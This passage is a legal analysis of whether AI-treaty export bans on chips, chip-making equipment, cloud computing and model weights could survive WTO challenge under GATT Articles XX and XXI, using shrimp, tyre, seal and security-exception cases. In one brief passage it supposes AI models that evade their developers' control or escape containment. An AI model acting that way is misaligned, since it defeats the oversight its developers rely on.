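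It is harder to say whether a country that bans chip exports can invoke Article XX(b) to protect people abroad. The article does not specify whose lives it covers, and the Appellate Body has twice left the question of protection abroad open. In the 1998 shrimp case, it declined to decide whether a member may protect only animals within its own jurisdiction. It noted that the endangered turtles migrate through American waters, among others, and found "a sufficient nexus" between them and the United States. In the 2014 seal case, which concerned animals killed mostly outside the European Union, it called the question important but did not decide it because neither side had argued it. *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality* (Vidigal and Donoghue, 2025) concludes that the Appellate Body allowed governments to pursue legitimate aims outside their own territory.

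A party can mostly avoid this question if the harm would also reach its own territory, as with ozone depletion. Damage to the ozone layer increases skin cancer, as the OECD notes, so a country that withholds CFCs from a non-party protects its own citizens along with everyone else's. Similarly, an engineered virus could spread from State A to a party, and an AI model running in State A could attack a party's hospitals over the internet. These links would be at least as close as the one between the United States and the turtles that sometimes swam through its waters.

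Other harms from AI would stay in State A. Its police might use the chips to track dissidents, or its companies might sell medical chatbots that give dangerous advice. The closest comparison is pesticides that the European Union bans on its own farms but lets companies make for export. The European Commission promised in October 2020 to end this trade, and the chemical industry objected that an export ban would conflict with trade rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and Public Eye, which both campaign for the ban, commissioned a legal opinion from Andrea Hamann, a law professor at the University of Strasbourg, who concluded that WTO rules are no obstacle (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023; Public Eye, *Legal opinion on banned pesticides exports*). The opinion is best read as one side's case, and no WTO panel has tested it.

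A ban on pesticide exports would be easier to defend as equal treatment than a ban on chip exports. The European Union would be refusing to sell abroad what it already forbids at home, while the parties to an AI treaty would keep using the chips and selling them to one another. However, the AI treaty's parties would have a stronger claim to be protecting their own people.

Article XX applies to exports as well as imports. One of its paragraphs expressly covers restrictions on exports of domestic materials, and the Appellate Body's necessity test refers to a measure's effect on "imports or exports".

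A party could also rely on Article XX(a), which covers measures necessary to protect public morals. The European Union used it to defend its ban on seal products, and the Appellate Body agreed, according to the WTO's summary of the case. The moral concern apparently has to be genuine. *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, notes that the ruling emphasised how much Europeans care about animal welfare. A party to an AI treaty might argue that its citizens think it wrong to supply a foreign police force with the means of repression. This argument would help most where Article XX(b) is weakest, because the morals are those of the party's own public even if the victims live elsewhere. Article XX(a) would be a poor main defence for a ban aimed at preventing catastrophe, because a government that lets its own companies train powerful models would have trouble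 explaining why its public finds the same work immoral in State A.

Article XX(h) is the only general exception that excuses a measure because an international agreement requires it. It covers only commodity agreements, such as those that once supported tin and coffee prices, and these must meet criteria that GATT members had the chance to reject but did not. Article XX has no similar exception for treaties on health, safety or the environment, so a party to an AI treaty has to show that the ban itself is necessary.

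### What "necessary" means

The standard test for whether a measure is "necessary" comes from a dispute over Korea's rules on selling beef. Korea made small shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef, and made supermarkets sell the two in separate areas, to stop butchers from passing off cheap foreign beef as the more expensive Korean kind. The Appellate Body held in 2000 that a necessary measure need not be indispensable, but must be much closer to indispensable than to merely making a contribution (reprinted in Weiler, Cho and colleagues, *International and Regional Trade Law*, 2017). A panel has to weigh the importance of the interest at stake, the measure's contribution to protecting it, and the harm to trade.

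Korea lost because it dealt with similar frauds by ordinary policing (record-keeping, investigations and fines) and could not show why butchers' shops needed a much stricter rule. Some sellers passed off dairy beef as prime beef, and restaurants, which sold about 45 per cent of imported beef, sometimes lied about its origin.

The parties to an AI treaty would face the same objection about inspections. If the treaty lets them run large numbers of chips in data centres that inspectors visit, State A could offer to admit inspectors and ask why inspection would not be an adequate safeguard on its territory too.

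A complete ban also has to achieve more than a milder measure does. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tyres collect water where mosquitoes breed. The piles can also catch fire and give off toxic smoke. In 2007 the Appellate Body agreed that a ban that restricts trade so severely could still be necessary, but only if it was likely to make a "material contribution" to its aim. It later explained in the seal case that this was not a fixed minimum for every measure.

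Brazil argued that drivers who could not buy imported retreads would buy either new tyres, which last longer, or Brazilian retreads, which reuse tyres already in the country. Either choice would reduce waste, and therefore disease. The Appellate Body did not require Brazil to estimate how many waste tyres its ban would prevent, though it said that estimates would have strengthened the case. It accepted the reasoning because the panel had tested each step against evidence. It also recognised that the results of some policies, such as those against climate change, appear only after a long time. A government can defend such a policy with projections, or with hypotheses that are "tested and supported by sufficient evidence".

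The parties might argue that a chip ban protects human life because training a dangerous model takes a great many advanced chips, which State A can neither make nor buy elsewhere. Without the parties' exports, nobody in State A could train such a model, which could kill people in the parties' territory.

The step about other suppliers is the easiest to test and could well decide the case. If State A could order from a major producer outside the treaty, the ban would contribute little, however grave the danger. The first step could weaken over time if developers learned to train equally capable models on fewer chips. The ban might no longer be necessary a decade after the treaty took effect, so a party would be wise to review its evidence every few years.

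### Proving a danger that has not happened

Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. WTO law gives governments a fair amount of room to act despite this kind of uncertainty. In 2001, ruling on Canada's challenge to a French asbestos ban, the Appellate Body held that a government may describe a risk to human life in qualitative terms and does not have to quantify it. It also allowed governments to rely in good faith on qualified and respected scientists whose opinion differs from the majority's.

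But France could point to many workers whom asbestos had already killed. Under the asbestos ruling, a government needs evidence of a risk even though it does not have to quantify it. A party would probably need experiments showing that existing models have dangerous abilities or evade their developers' control, along with experts who could explain why larger models would be worse. Its defence would be more convincing if it had also stopped its own companies from training such models. If it subsidised the same work at home while calling the danger intolerable abroad, the panel would have reason to suspect another motive.

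In 1990, Thailand defended a ban on importing foreign cigarettes before a GATT panel on health grounds (case summary reprinted in Weiler and Cho 2006, *The Law of Regional Economic Integration in the American Hemisphere*). Nobody disputed that smoking is harmful, and the World Health Organization advised the panel that Western cigarettes were easier for women and teenagers to take up. But Thailand's state tobacco monopoly kept selling its own cigarettes. The panel found that the ban was not necessary because Thailand could have protected health in other ways, such as by banning all cigarette advertising. Proof of a serious danger is therefore not enough to justify a ban if a less restrictive measure would deal with the danger.

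### Milder alternatives to a ban

The complaining member has to propose the alternatives. The member defending the ban can then answer that an alternative would not provide its chosen level of protection, is merely theoretical, or would impose an undue burden. Members have wide freedom to choose that level. Brazil chose to reduce the risks from waste tyres "to the maximum extent possible", and the Appellate Body judged every alternative against that standard. Canada's proposal that France allow the controlled use of asbestos failed because France wanted to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease altogether. But the level a member claims to have chosen has to be believable. The Appellate Body doubted Korea's claim that it meant to eliminate fraud in the sale of beef.

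State A would probably propose licences with end-use checks. An exporter would sell a fixed number of chips to a named data centre, State A's government would certify their use, and officials from the exporting country would visit. Korea objected to a similar proposal because investigations uncover fraud only after it has happened. That argument failed, but it is much stronger for AI. A court can still fine a butcher after a fraud, but once a laboratory has trained a dangerous model, it can copy the weights and send them anywhere, and no inspector can undo that. In the tyre case, the Appellate Body also preferred preventing waste to disposing of it afterwards, partly because disposal carried its own risks.

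Chips that report their location could reveal that a company in State B had resold its chips to State A, but not what a laboratory in State A was training on chips that had never moved. On their own, they are a weak alternative to the ban for State A. State B has its own regulator to watch how companies use the chips, so there they could address the main remaining risk, which is resale. A party could call this alternative theoretical if manufacturers were unable to supply enough tamper-resistant chips, but it could hardly do so if it already required the same device on chips that it sold to other parties.

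The parties might also argue that these measures complement the ban. The Appellate Body rejected several alternatives to Brazil's ban because Brazil was already using them alongside it, and replacing one part of the policy with another would have weakened the whole. That argument would work for tracking smuggled chips. It would be less convincing for inspections in State A, because a total ban would leave no lawful exports to inspect.

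A third possibility is to let State A rent computers that stay in a party's territory. The party could monitor the training and cut off a customer who broke the rules, and State A would still get much of the economic benefit. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI allows this, but the example clause also bans large-scale cloud computing, which makes the chip ban harder to defend. If the parties needed an exception for the cloud ban itself, they would have to rely on GATS Article XIV, whose exceptions for health and public morals also require a measure to be "necessary".

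| Banned export | Milder alternative | Would it defeat the ban for State A? | Would it defeat the ban for State B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Licences, inspections and location reporting | Probably not, unless State A admits inspectors with real powers | Probably |
| Chip-making equipment | Licences and factory inspections | Probably not, since a factory can keep making chips after inspections stop | Possibly |
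| Large-scale cloud computing | Checks on customers and monitoring of large jobs | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Model weights | Paid access to the model without the weights | Probably not, since nobody can recall a copied file | Possibly |

### The shrimp ban that failed and the one that passed

A necessary ban can still fail under the chapeau, the opening paragraph of Article XX. The shrimp dispute is the best guide because the Appellate Body ruled on the same American law twice and reached opposite results.

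American shrimp boats must generally fit their nets with turtle excluder devices, which let trapped turtles escape. A 1989 law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, unless the American government had certified the exporting country. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and a WTO panel ruled that a government may not make access to its market depend on another country's conservation policy. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this reasoning in 1998, saying that such conditions might be a common feature of the measures that Article XX permits. The ban also passed the first stage under Article XX(g), on conserving natural resources, partly because it exempted farmed shrimp and other shrimp whose capture did not endanger turtles. Article XX(g) requires only that a measure "relate to" conservation, which is easier to meet than the necessity test that a chip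 ban would face.

The United States lost because of how it had applied the law. Officials certified only countries with essentially the same programme as the American one, and ignored other ways of protecting turtles. They also shut out shrimp caught with the approved device if it came from an uncertified country's waters. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles, and suggested that the United States was more concerned with getting other governments to copy its rules.

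The United States had also negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. It concluded a convention on sea turtles with governments in the Americas in 1996, but proposed no agreement to the four complainants until after its ban had taken effect, and even then did little more than exchange documents. Fourteen countries around the Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to introduce the devices. All other countries had four months, including India, which estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States explained that the device was still undeveloped when the first group had to adopt it and had since improved, but the Appellate Body was not persuaded. It acknowledged that an American court's decisions had led to the different periods, but held that a state is responsible for what its courts do. Countries seeking certification also got no formal hearing,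 and no written reasons if they were refused.

In July 1999 the United States issued new guidelines. A country could qualify for certification with any programme "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, even if its boats did not use the device. Officials had to consider local conditions and other protections, such as those for nesting beaches. If a country seemed likely to be refused, officials had to explain why and suggest what it could do to qualify. Shrimp caught with the device could enter even from uncertified countries. American diplomats also took part in talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, where governments adopted a memorandum in July 2000.

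In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's argument that the United States had to conclude a treaty before imposing a ban. Such a requirement would have let any country at the talks stop the United States from meeting its WTO obligations by refusing to agree. The United States had to put comparable effort into negotiating with each group of countries, but it did not have to reach an agreement. The Appellate Body upheld the ban for as long as those efforts continued. Malaysia had also complained that the guidelines made no specific provision for its conditions, but it had never applied for certification, and the Appellate Body would not speculate about how an application would have turned out.

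The parties to an AI treaty would probably compare well with the United States on negotiation, since they would have a treaty to offer. But the example clause is inflexible. It bans exports to State B even though State B's controls are as good as the treaty's, much as the first American measure shut out shrimp from boats that used the approved device.

### Why the treaty itself is not an excuse

A party might reply that it has no choice, because the treaty forbids it to sell to State B. Brazil made a similar argument in the tyre case. It had exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, from its import ban after Uruguay challenged the ban before a Mercosur tribunal and won. The panel accepted this explanation because obeying a tribunal is not capricious and the exempted imports were small. Those imports had reached 2,000 tonnes a year by 2004, compared with 14,000 tonnes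 a year from the European Communities before the ban.

The Appellate Body reversed the panel on both points. A retreaded tyre from Uruguay turns into the same waste as one from Europe, so the exemption had nothing to do with the ban's health aim and slightly undermined it. The small quantities did not excuse the exemption, because the reason for it mattered more. Brazil had acted rationally, but even rational discrimination can be arbitrary or unjustifiable if the reason for it is unrelated to the measure's aim. In a passage included by Weiler and colleagues, the Appellate Body adds that Brazil could have defended the ban on health grounds before the Mercosur tribunal but had not done so, and that its Mercosur and WTO obligations did not necessarily conflict.

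Brazil's courts also let companies import used tyres to retread in Brazil, about 10.5 million of them in 2005, even though the law banned such imports. The Appellate Body found this discrimination unjustifiable too. An AI treaty's parties would run a similar risk if they cut off State A but let a favoured ally outside the treaty keep buying chips, or if they kept supplying a party that ignored the controls.

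A party could still defend a treaty ban after the tyre ruling. Brazil's obligation to Mercosur worked against its health policy, whereas an AI treaty's ban would usually serve the same aim as the treaty's other controls. But the party would have to explain why selling to State B is more dangerous than selling to another party, rather than just cite the article that forbids the sale.

Parties should also make equal efforts to help different countries use an exemption. The European Union's seal ban failed under the chapeau because of flaws in its exception for traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. According to ASIL, the European Union had not tried to make those hunts less cruel, and the exception's vague wording could let in products that should not qualify. The European Union had also helped Greenland's Inuit to use the exception but had not made the same effort with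 Canada's Inuit. *WTO Seals* (2014), a post on a trade-law blog, describes that last criticism as hard to understand, since the Canadian Inuit had so far preferred litigation to cooperation, but argues that the European Union could easily address it. By the same reasoning, parties that helped State B to qualify for an exemption should offer State A similar help.

### Whether membership is a relevant condition

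The chapeau's limits on discrimination apply only between countries "where the same conditions prevail". The main legal dispute about non-party measures is whether joining a treaty changes a country's conditions.

Defenders of such measures argue that a widely supported treaty, open to every state, is the best evidence a government could offer of necessity and good faith. In the first shrimp ruling, the Appellate Body quoted the 1992 Rio Declaration's call for governments to base measures against global environmental problems on international consensus as far as possible. It also cited a 1996 report in which WTO members endorsed multilateral solutions. Defenders reason that if serious attempts to negotiate were enough to justify the revised shrimp ban, a completed treaty should count for more. Under an AI treaty, governments that buy chips as well as those that sell them would have agreed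 that the danger justified the restrictions. Defenders also argue that if outsiders cannot veto a measure while talks continue, they should not be able to block it by refusing to join the treaty.

This argument is persuasive only if the treaty has broad and willing support. An agreement written by two chip-producing powers and signed by other countries to protect their supply would be weaker evidence. The ban itself makes it harder to tell why governments joined, because one might join for fear of losing its chips rather than because it believes in the danger. The treaty would also have to be open in practice, and Territory C would dispute that it is.

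On the opposing view, the relevant "conditions" are facts about the danger, such as what laboratories may train, who inspects them and whether companies resell their chips. Membership is not one of these conditions, because ratifying a treaty doesn't by itself change any of those facts. State B already has the controls, while some parties might be years from adopting them, as dozens of parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention were in 2022. A ban that cuts off State B but supplies those parties distinguishes countries by their legal status rather than the risk they pose.

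Defenders can answer that a party to the treaty accepts inspectors, reports its data and promises to keep its controls in place. State B has made no such promise, and its parliament could repeal its laws next year, with thousands of imported chips already installed. This is a good reason to ask State B for inspections and a binding promise before selling to it. But once State B has given both, the parties have no safety reason to refuse.

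The second view is therefore more convincing on whether a ban can depend on membership alone. It fits both the shrimp rulings, which required the United States to look at what each country actually did, and the reasoning behind the compliance exemption that the Montreal Protocol's negotiators wrote in 1987. The defenders' argument is better at showing that the aim is genuine and that outsiders had a fair chance to take part. A treaty can be strong evidence of both and still discriminate unjustifiably against a country that meets its standards.

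### The likely result for State A and State B

State A has no AI controls, so its conditions differ from those of a party that enforces the treaty. The parties could probably satisfy the chapeau if they had invited State A to the negotiations, offered it technical help, given it a hearing and agreed to accept different controls that worked as well as theirs. The 12 months' notice might weaken their case. If parties had three years to set up their own controls, State A could complain, as the Asian shrimp exporters did, that others had far more time.

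The case would then depend mostly on necessity. If the evidence of danger were strong and every major chip producer had joined the treaty, the parties would have a somewhat better than even chance of defending the bans on chips and chip-making equipment against State A. If a major producer had not joined, they would probably lose. They would probably also lose on cloud computing if State A could prove a breach of the GATS, because a party can supervise computers on its own territory without banning foreign customers.

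State B should win against the example clause as it stands. It could propose inspected sales as a milder alternative and argue under the chapeau that the parties treat it worse than countries with the same or weaker controls. If the clause had a compliance exemption that depended only on whether State B's controls were comparable in effectiveness, the parties would either sell it the chips or give reasons for refusing based on the danger. If State B refused inspections, the parties could justify refusing to sell to it.

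The exemption would also help the parties against State A. Without it, State A could cite State B's treatment as evidence that the ban punishes countries for not joining and has little to do with safety. A panel that agreed could reject the whole defence under the chapeau, even though State A had no controls.

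## Justifying the ban under the security exception

A party sued by State B would have good reason to prefer the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, to the general exceptions. Article XXI has no chapeau, so a panel would not ask whether the ban treats State B worse than a party with weaker controls. But the sued party would have to show that the ban fits one of the three kinds of security measure that governments listed in 1947.

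### The wording of Article XXI(b)

Article XXI(b) covers any action a member takes "which it considers necessary" to protect "its essential security interests", if the action fits at least one of three sub-paragraphs.

Sub-paragraph (i) covers only actions that relate to nuclear materials, such as uranium. It would therefore not cover a ban on trade in chips, even though people who propose AI treaties often compare chips with enriched uranium.

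Sub-paragraph (ii), the military-supply provision, covers trade in "arms, ammunition and implements of war" and trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". A government can invoke it in peacetime.

Sub-paragraph (iii), the emergency provision, covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The services agreement has its own security exception, GATS Article XIV *bis* (reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). It covers services that provision a military establishment, and it requires members to inform the WTO's services council of their security measures as fully as possible. A party that banned exports of cloud computing might need to invoke this exception as well as the GATT one.

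American officials drafted most of Article XXI, and they disagreed about how much freedom it should give governments. One thought it would be better to abandon the planned trade charter than to let governments escape it on the "simple pretext" of national security. The officials who wanted tighter limits won a vote within the delegation. An American delegate then told other governments that an exception for anything relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". The delegate's example of an emergency was the two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it strictly controlled its trade because other countries were fighting.

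### The American case for letting each government decide

The United States argues that only the government taking a security measure may judge whether the exception covers it. Lawyers call such an exception self-judging.

The argument starts from the words "which it considers", which come before the three sub-paragraphs and can apply to all of them, as even the first panel to reject the American view conceded. These words do not appear in Article XX, even in the paragraphs that require a measure to be necessary, so the drafters evidently wanted to treat security differently.

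There are practical reasons too. A government may know of a threat only from secret intelligence, and Article XXI(a) lets it withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. A panel of trade specialists would then have to judge the threat without the best evidence. This matters a great deal for AI, because publishing proof that a model can help someone make a weapon could be dangerous. A government would also probably ignore a panel's ruling against a measure it thought its citizens' lives depended on.

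The United States also relies on history. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against Eastern Europe. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) recounts that GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, and that Cuba's delegate said Article XXI overrode the rule against discrimination. In 2019 the United States told WTO members that the European Union, Canada and Russia had all taken the American view when other countries complained about their security measures.

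The main weakness of this position is that it makes the three sub-paragraphs redundant. If a government could decide for itself that it had banned toys "in time of war", mentioning war would have served no purpose. Governments can write an exception without such limits when they want one, as the United States, Mexico and Canada did in their 2020 trade agreement. It lets each country apply measures it considers necessary for its essential security, without listing any circumstances.

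The 1949 vote is weak support. Members heard both sides and voted on whether the United States had met its obligations, which would have been unnecessary if only the United States could judge that. They also gave no detailed reasons, and they voted early in the Cold War, on a complaint from a Communist government.

If the American view prevailed, the example clause would survive a challenge from any of the three outsiders, but nearly any retaliation would survive a challenge too. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after Washington tightened its chip controls. State A could likewise cut off minerals that the parties' chip factories need, and defend this simply by invoking the same exception.

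### Four disputes since 2019

Panels have rejected the American position every time they have considered it.

The first case began after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods travelling by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in 2016. Russia made them detour through Belarus and banned some altogether. Ukraine complained, and 17 other members joined as third parties, according to the WTO panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019).

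The panel held that it would decide whether there was a war or other emergency, because that is a matter of fact. Russia could define its own essential security interests and decide what was necessary to protect them, provided it acted in good faith. That meant Russia had to explain those interests, and a government must explain them more fully the further the situation is from armed conflict. The measure also had to be a plausible way to protect those interests.

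The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". Political and economic disputes do not count unless they involve defence, military or public-order interests. Russia gave little explanation and at one point described the situation only as a hypothetical. It still won, because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict.

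The next case arose after Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar in June 2017. The Qatari broadcaster beIN could not get Saudi lawyers to defend its copyrights, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ, a company that pirated its programmes. The panel applied the identically worded security exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. It found that an emergency existed and accepted the obstacles to hiring lawyers because they fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. But prosecuting beoutQ would not have required contact with Qataris, and the piracy also hurt European football leagues. The panel therefore found no plausible link between the failure to prosecute and Saudi security.

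In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, saying that its security required them. *United States – Section 232 Steel and Aluminium Measures*, a Japanese commentary by Kobayashi, reports that the WTO panels held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity. General concerns about military supplies and critical infrastructure were not enough.

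The last case concerned an American rule that goods made in Hong Kong must carry the label "China". The United States was responding to what it saw as the erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy and its people's rights. The panel defined an emergency as a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations, and found that the situation did not meet that definition. It declined to say that every emergency must involve military interests. It also required the United States to specify which sub-paragraph it was using, so a party to an AI treaty could not cite Article XXI only as a whole.

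| Dispute | Report | Security defence | What happened to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit | April 2019 | Succeeded | WTO members adopted it in April 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights | June 2020 | Succeeded on access to lawyers, failed on the refusal to prosecute | Saudi Arabia appealed; Qatar ended the dispute in April 2022 without adoption |
| US – Steel and Aluminium (four complaints) | December 2022 | Failed | The United States appealed in early 2023 |
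| US – Origin Marking | December 2022 | Failed | The United States appealed in early 2023 |

The Appellate Body cannot hear these appeals, so the American reports remain unadopted. The Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* points out that only the Russian report has been adopted and that the Saudi one lacks formal legal status. Even an adopted report binds only the governments in that dispute. A future panel would probably still follow the reports' shared reasoning, since panels have now reached similar conclusions about the sub-paragraphs several times. But a ruling might not change much in practice. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO rejects US 'Made in China' labeling on Hong Kong goods*, the United States said after losing the Hong Kong case that it would keep the labels and would not cede decisions about its essential security to the WTO.

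### Whether AI chips are military supplies

The military-supply provision does not require an emergency, so it looks like the easier route for a party. Jaffe infers from the Hong Kong ruling that panels would apply it less strictly than the emergency provision, because it describes a kind of trade rather than a sufficiently grave situation.

Most AI chips go to civilian buyers, which makes the ban harder to justify under this exception. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) argues that a government must satisfy a "purpose test" by showing that the trade it restricts is meant to supply a military establishment, and that it had reason to believe so when it imposed the restriction. Under this test, it is not enough that an army could use the goods.

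The negotiators discussed a similar problem in 1947. Australia's delegate asked about iron ore that would go first to ordinary smelters and later to a foreign army. The American delegate answered that a country could restrict such exports if satisfied that the purpose of the sale was to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately". Australia also wanted to allow export restrictions needed for a country's "long-term plans" for defence. Canada's delegate objected that such plans could include almost anything, and the negotiators added only the words "directly or indirectly". American officials had earlier noted that the exception would cover only the specific shipments meant for the military.

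Suppose companies in State A order 100,000 chips, and its defence ministry plans to use 3,000 of them. On the narrow reading, a party could withhold those 3,000 and any others it had reason to think the army would take or rent. It would have to allow the sale of the rest to the banks, hospitals and universities that ordered them. A party could reply that this division is artificial because, unlike iron ore, which can be made into a gun only once, the same data centre can be used to translate documents in the morning and plan air strikes in the afternoon. This is a fair point about the danger, but it also makes it harder to show that any particular sale has a military purpose.

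Svetlicinii and Su would apply the purpose test twice. When a government puts a product on its control list, it would need evidence of possible military uses. When it refuses a licence, it would need reasons to think that the particular shipment was likely to reach a military. Advanced AI chips would easily meet the first requirement. The example clause would be hard to justify under the second, because it bans every sale to a non-party without any review of individual shipments.

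The United States was in a stronger position in 1949 because its officials reviewed each application. One exporter had declared that some ball bearings were for farm machinery, but experts concluded from their size and precision that they were for aircraft or other military uses. A party with a blanket ban could not offer such evidence about the chips it refused to sell.

In practice, a panel might require less evidence. Governments can keep their intelligence secret under Article XXI(a), and panels have relied mainly on public information. Svetlicinii and Su fear that a panel might therefore accept proof that a product has potential military uses, even if nobody shows that an army is buying it. If panels took that approach, the military-supply provision would cover most restrictions on advanced chips, and the purpose test would rule out very little.

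A more basic problem is that the treaty's main aim is to stop anyone, not just militaries, from training a dangerous model, and the most likely offender might be a company or a university. Selling chips to a civilian laboratory does not supply a military establishment, however great the danger that the laboratory will lose control of its model. The defence is weaker still against a friendly country. A party that sells fighter aircraft to State B could hardly argue in good faith that its security depends on keeping chips from State B's air force.

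The weights of a model built to guide missiles might count as implements of war, if a panel accepted that a file can be one. The weights of a general-purpose model that can also write computer viruses would raise the same questions as the chips.

### Scholars on the current American chip controls

The United States has defended its controls on chips for China by saying that security is a political matter the WTO cannot review. Scholars have therefore had to work out the detailed defence themselves.

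Jaffe finds the legality of the controls a close call and thinks the military-supply provision is the best defence. News reports indicate that Chinese military bodies have obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban, which helps show that at least some of the trade supplies an army. Jaffe also doubts that the controls breach the most-favoured-nation rule, partly because the governments that challenged China's limits on rare-earth exports did not invoke it. That is a weak reason for doubt, because China limited exports to every country and treated none better than another.

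Jaffe draws on an earlier article by Kentaro Ikeda, who would ask how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how sensitive their military uses are, and whether the country restricting them faces military tension. Ikeda would treat chips made to military specifications as implements of war. For ordinary high-performance chips, he would require evidence about who was buying them.

Svetlicinii and Su do not say whether the American controls are lawful, but their test is hard to meet. China argues that the chips are mainly for civilian use and that the controls aim to preserve America's technological lead. It also complains that the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements. A longer list makes it harder to show that every item on it supplies an army.

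Kim (2025), in *Chip Security*, is more pessimistic about the exception, though the article is mainly about American subsidies for chip factories. Kim argues that panels have confined the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations, and that the subsidies would fail this test. That reading is a little too narrow, because the panel in the Russian case also mentioned heightened tension and general instability. Still, the United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals and trade heavily. Kim's argument suggests that the United States would lose if it relied only on the emergency provision.

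The disagreement is therefore largely about which sub-paragraph the United States would use and how much evidence a panel would demand. Even the optimistic view would be of little help to the drafters of an AI treaty, because Jaffe's argument depends on evidence about a particular rival's army, and a party would have no such evidence about most non-parties.

### Whether a dangerous technology can be an emergency

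A party could instead argue that advanced AI has created an emergency in international relations. The danger crosses borders, governments have thought it serious enough to negotiate a treaty, and an uncontrolled model could kill more people than many wars. The Russian panel quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency partly as a "condition of danger or disaster throughout a region", which does not require a dispute between states. The Hong Kong panel left open whether an emergency could exist without military interests at stake. A technology that could kill millions surely also threatens a state's "essential security interests", which the Russian panel took to include protecting the state's population from external threats.

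The obstacle is the phrase "in international relations", because a danger can be international without being an emergency in the relations between states. If every government feared the same technology and they were cooperating calmly to control it, their relations would be fairly good, and the Hong Kong panel's test of a breakdown or near-breakdown would not be met. The steel panels' comparison with war would also be hard to meet before the technology had caused harm. In those cases, the United States had blamed its steel industry's troubles on worldwide overcapacity, so the panels had already considered a claim that a shared global problem was a security emergency, though a far less deadly one.

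Timing is another difficulty, because the dictionary also associates emergencies with situations that arise unexpectedly and require urgent action. The ban in the example clause would follow years of negotiation, start after another 12 months, and then apply indefinitely. A state of emergency can last for years, as it did between Russia and Ukraine, but a government that can wait a year to act will find it harder to show that it is in one.

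Article XXI therefore probably does not cover a chip ban that rests only on the general danger of AI. The parties would have a much better case if the danger had already damaged relations between states. For example, if State A were openly building a model that its neighbours thought could disable their defences, and those neighbours had put their forces on alert, that would be heightened tension of a familiar kind, caused by AI. An attack by an AI system that one government blamed on another might also qualify.

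The treaty could declare that advanced AI is an emergency. This would be useful evidence of what the parties believed, but a panel would still decide for itself whether there was an emergency, and non-parties would not have agreed to the declaration.

The outcome could thus depend more on when the ban applied than on how well the parties had designed it. A panel might accept a crude ban adopted during a military crisis but reject a careful one adopted to prevent the crisis. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, criticise panels for focusing on when a government may act and paying too little attention to what it does.

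### Outsiders with whom there is no quarrel

Even a real crisis with State A would not obviously justify a ban on exports to State B. In the Saudi case the panel asked whether an emergency existed "between the disputing parties", and no such emergency would exist between State B and a treaty party on good terms with it.

The text of Article XXI does not require the emergency to involve the country whose trade suffers. The American delegate's example from 1947 suggests that it need not, since the United States controlled its trade before it was at war with anyone. Russia's transit restrictions also hurt buyers in Kazakhstan, which belonged to the same economic union as Russia. Kazakhstan did not bring a complaint, so the panel did not have to decide whether the emergency with Ukraine would have been a defence against one.

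A party could therefore argue that it must withhold chips from State B because State B's companies might resell them to State A. If some chips had already reached State A that way, the argument would probably meet the low standard of plausibility that panels have applied. It would be less plausible if State B controlled its exports as strictly as the parties did. The party might then be in the same position as Saudi Arabia in the beoutQ dispute, where the emergency was genuine but the measure had nothing to do with it. Even so, State B would find it harder to win than under Article XX, because a panel would not require the party to choose the least restrictive measure.

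A ban on trade with Territory C might be easier to justify, because places that few governments recognise are often in dispute with a powerful neighbour, and a panel might well find latent armed conflict or heightened tension there. A party could say it feared the neighbour would seize Territory C's data centres. The party would still have to explain why a seizure threatened its own security, since Article XXI protects only the essential interests of the state that invokes it.

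That last requirement also matters for the treaty as a whole. If fifty parties banned exports, each one that was sued would need its own defence. A country next to State A might easily show that it was protecting itself. That might be much harder for a distant country with almost no army that had stopped selling parts for chip-making machines because the treaty required it to.

### Proposals to replace review with a right to rebalance

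Monicken (2023) reported in *U.S. appeals national security cases to defunct WTO Appellate Body* that when the United States appealed the 2022 rulings, its ambassador to the WTO, María Pagán, called for an "authoritative interpretation" of the security exception. Under the WTO's founding agreement, such an interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the members, or 125 of the current 166. In reform proposals made before the WTO's March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States again argued that each government should judge its own security needs. The conference did not settle the question.

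In 2019 Simon Lester and Huan Zhu proposed a compromise in which a government could keep its security measure, but a government hurt by it could "rebalance" trade by withdrawing concessions of similar value, without first having to prove that the measure was unlawful. They borrowed the idea from the WTO's rules on safeguards, which are temporary restrictions that protect an industry from a surge of imports.

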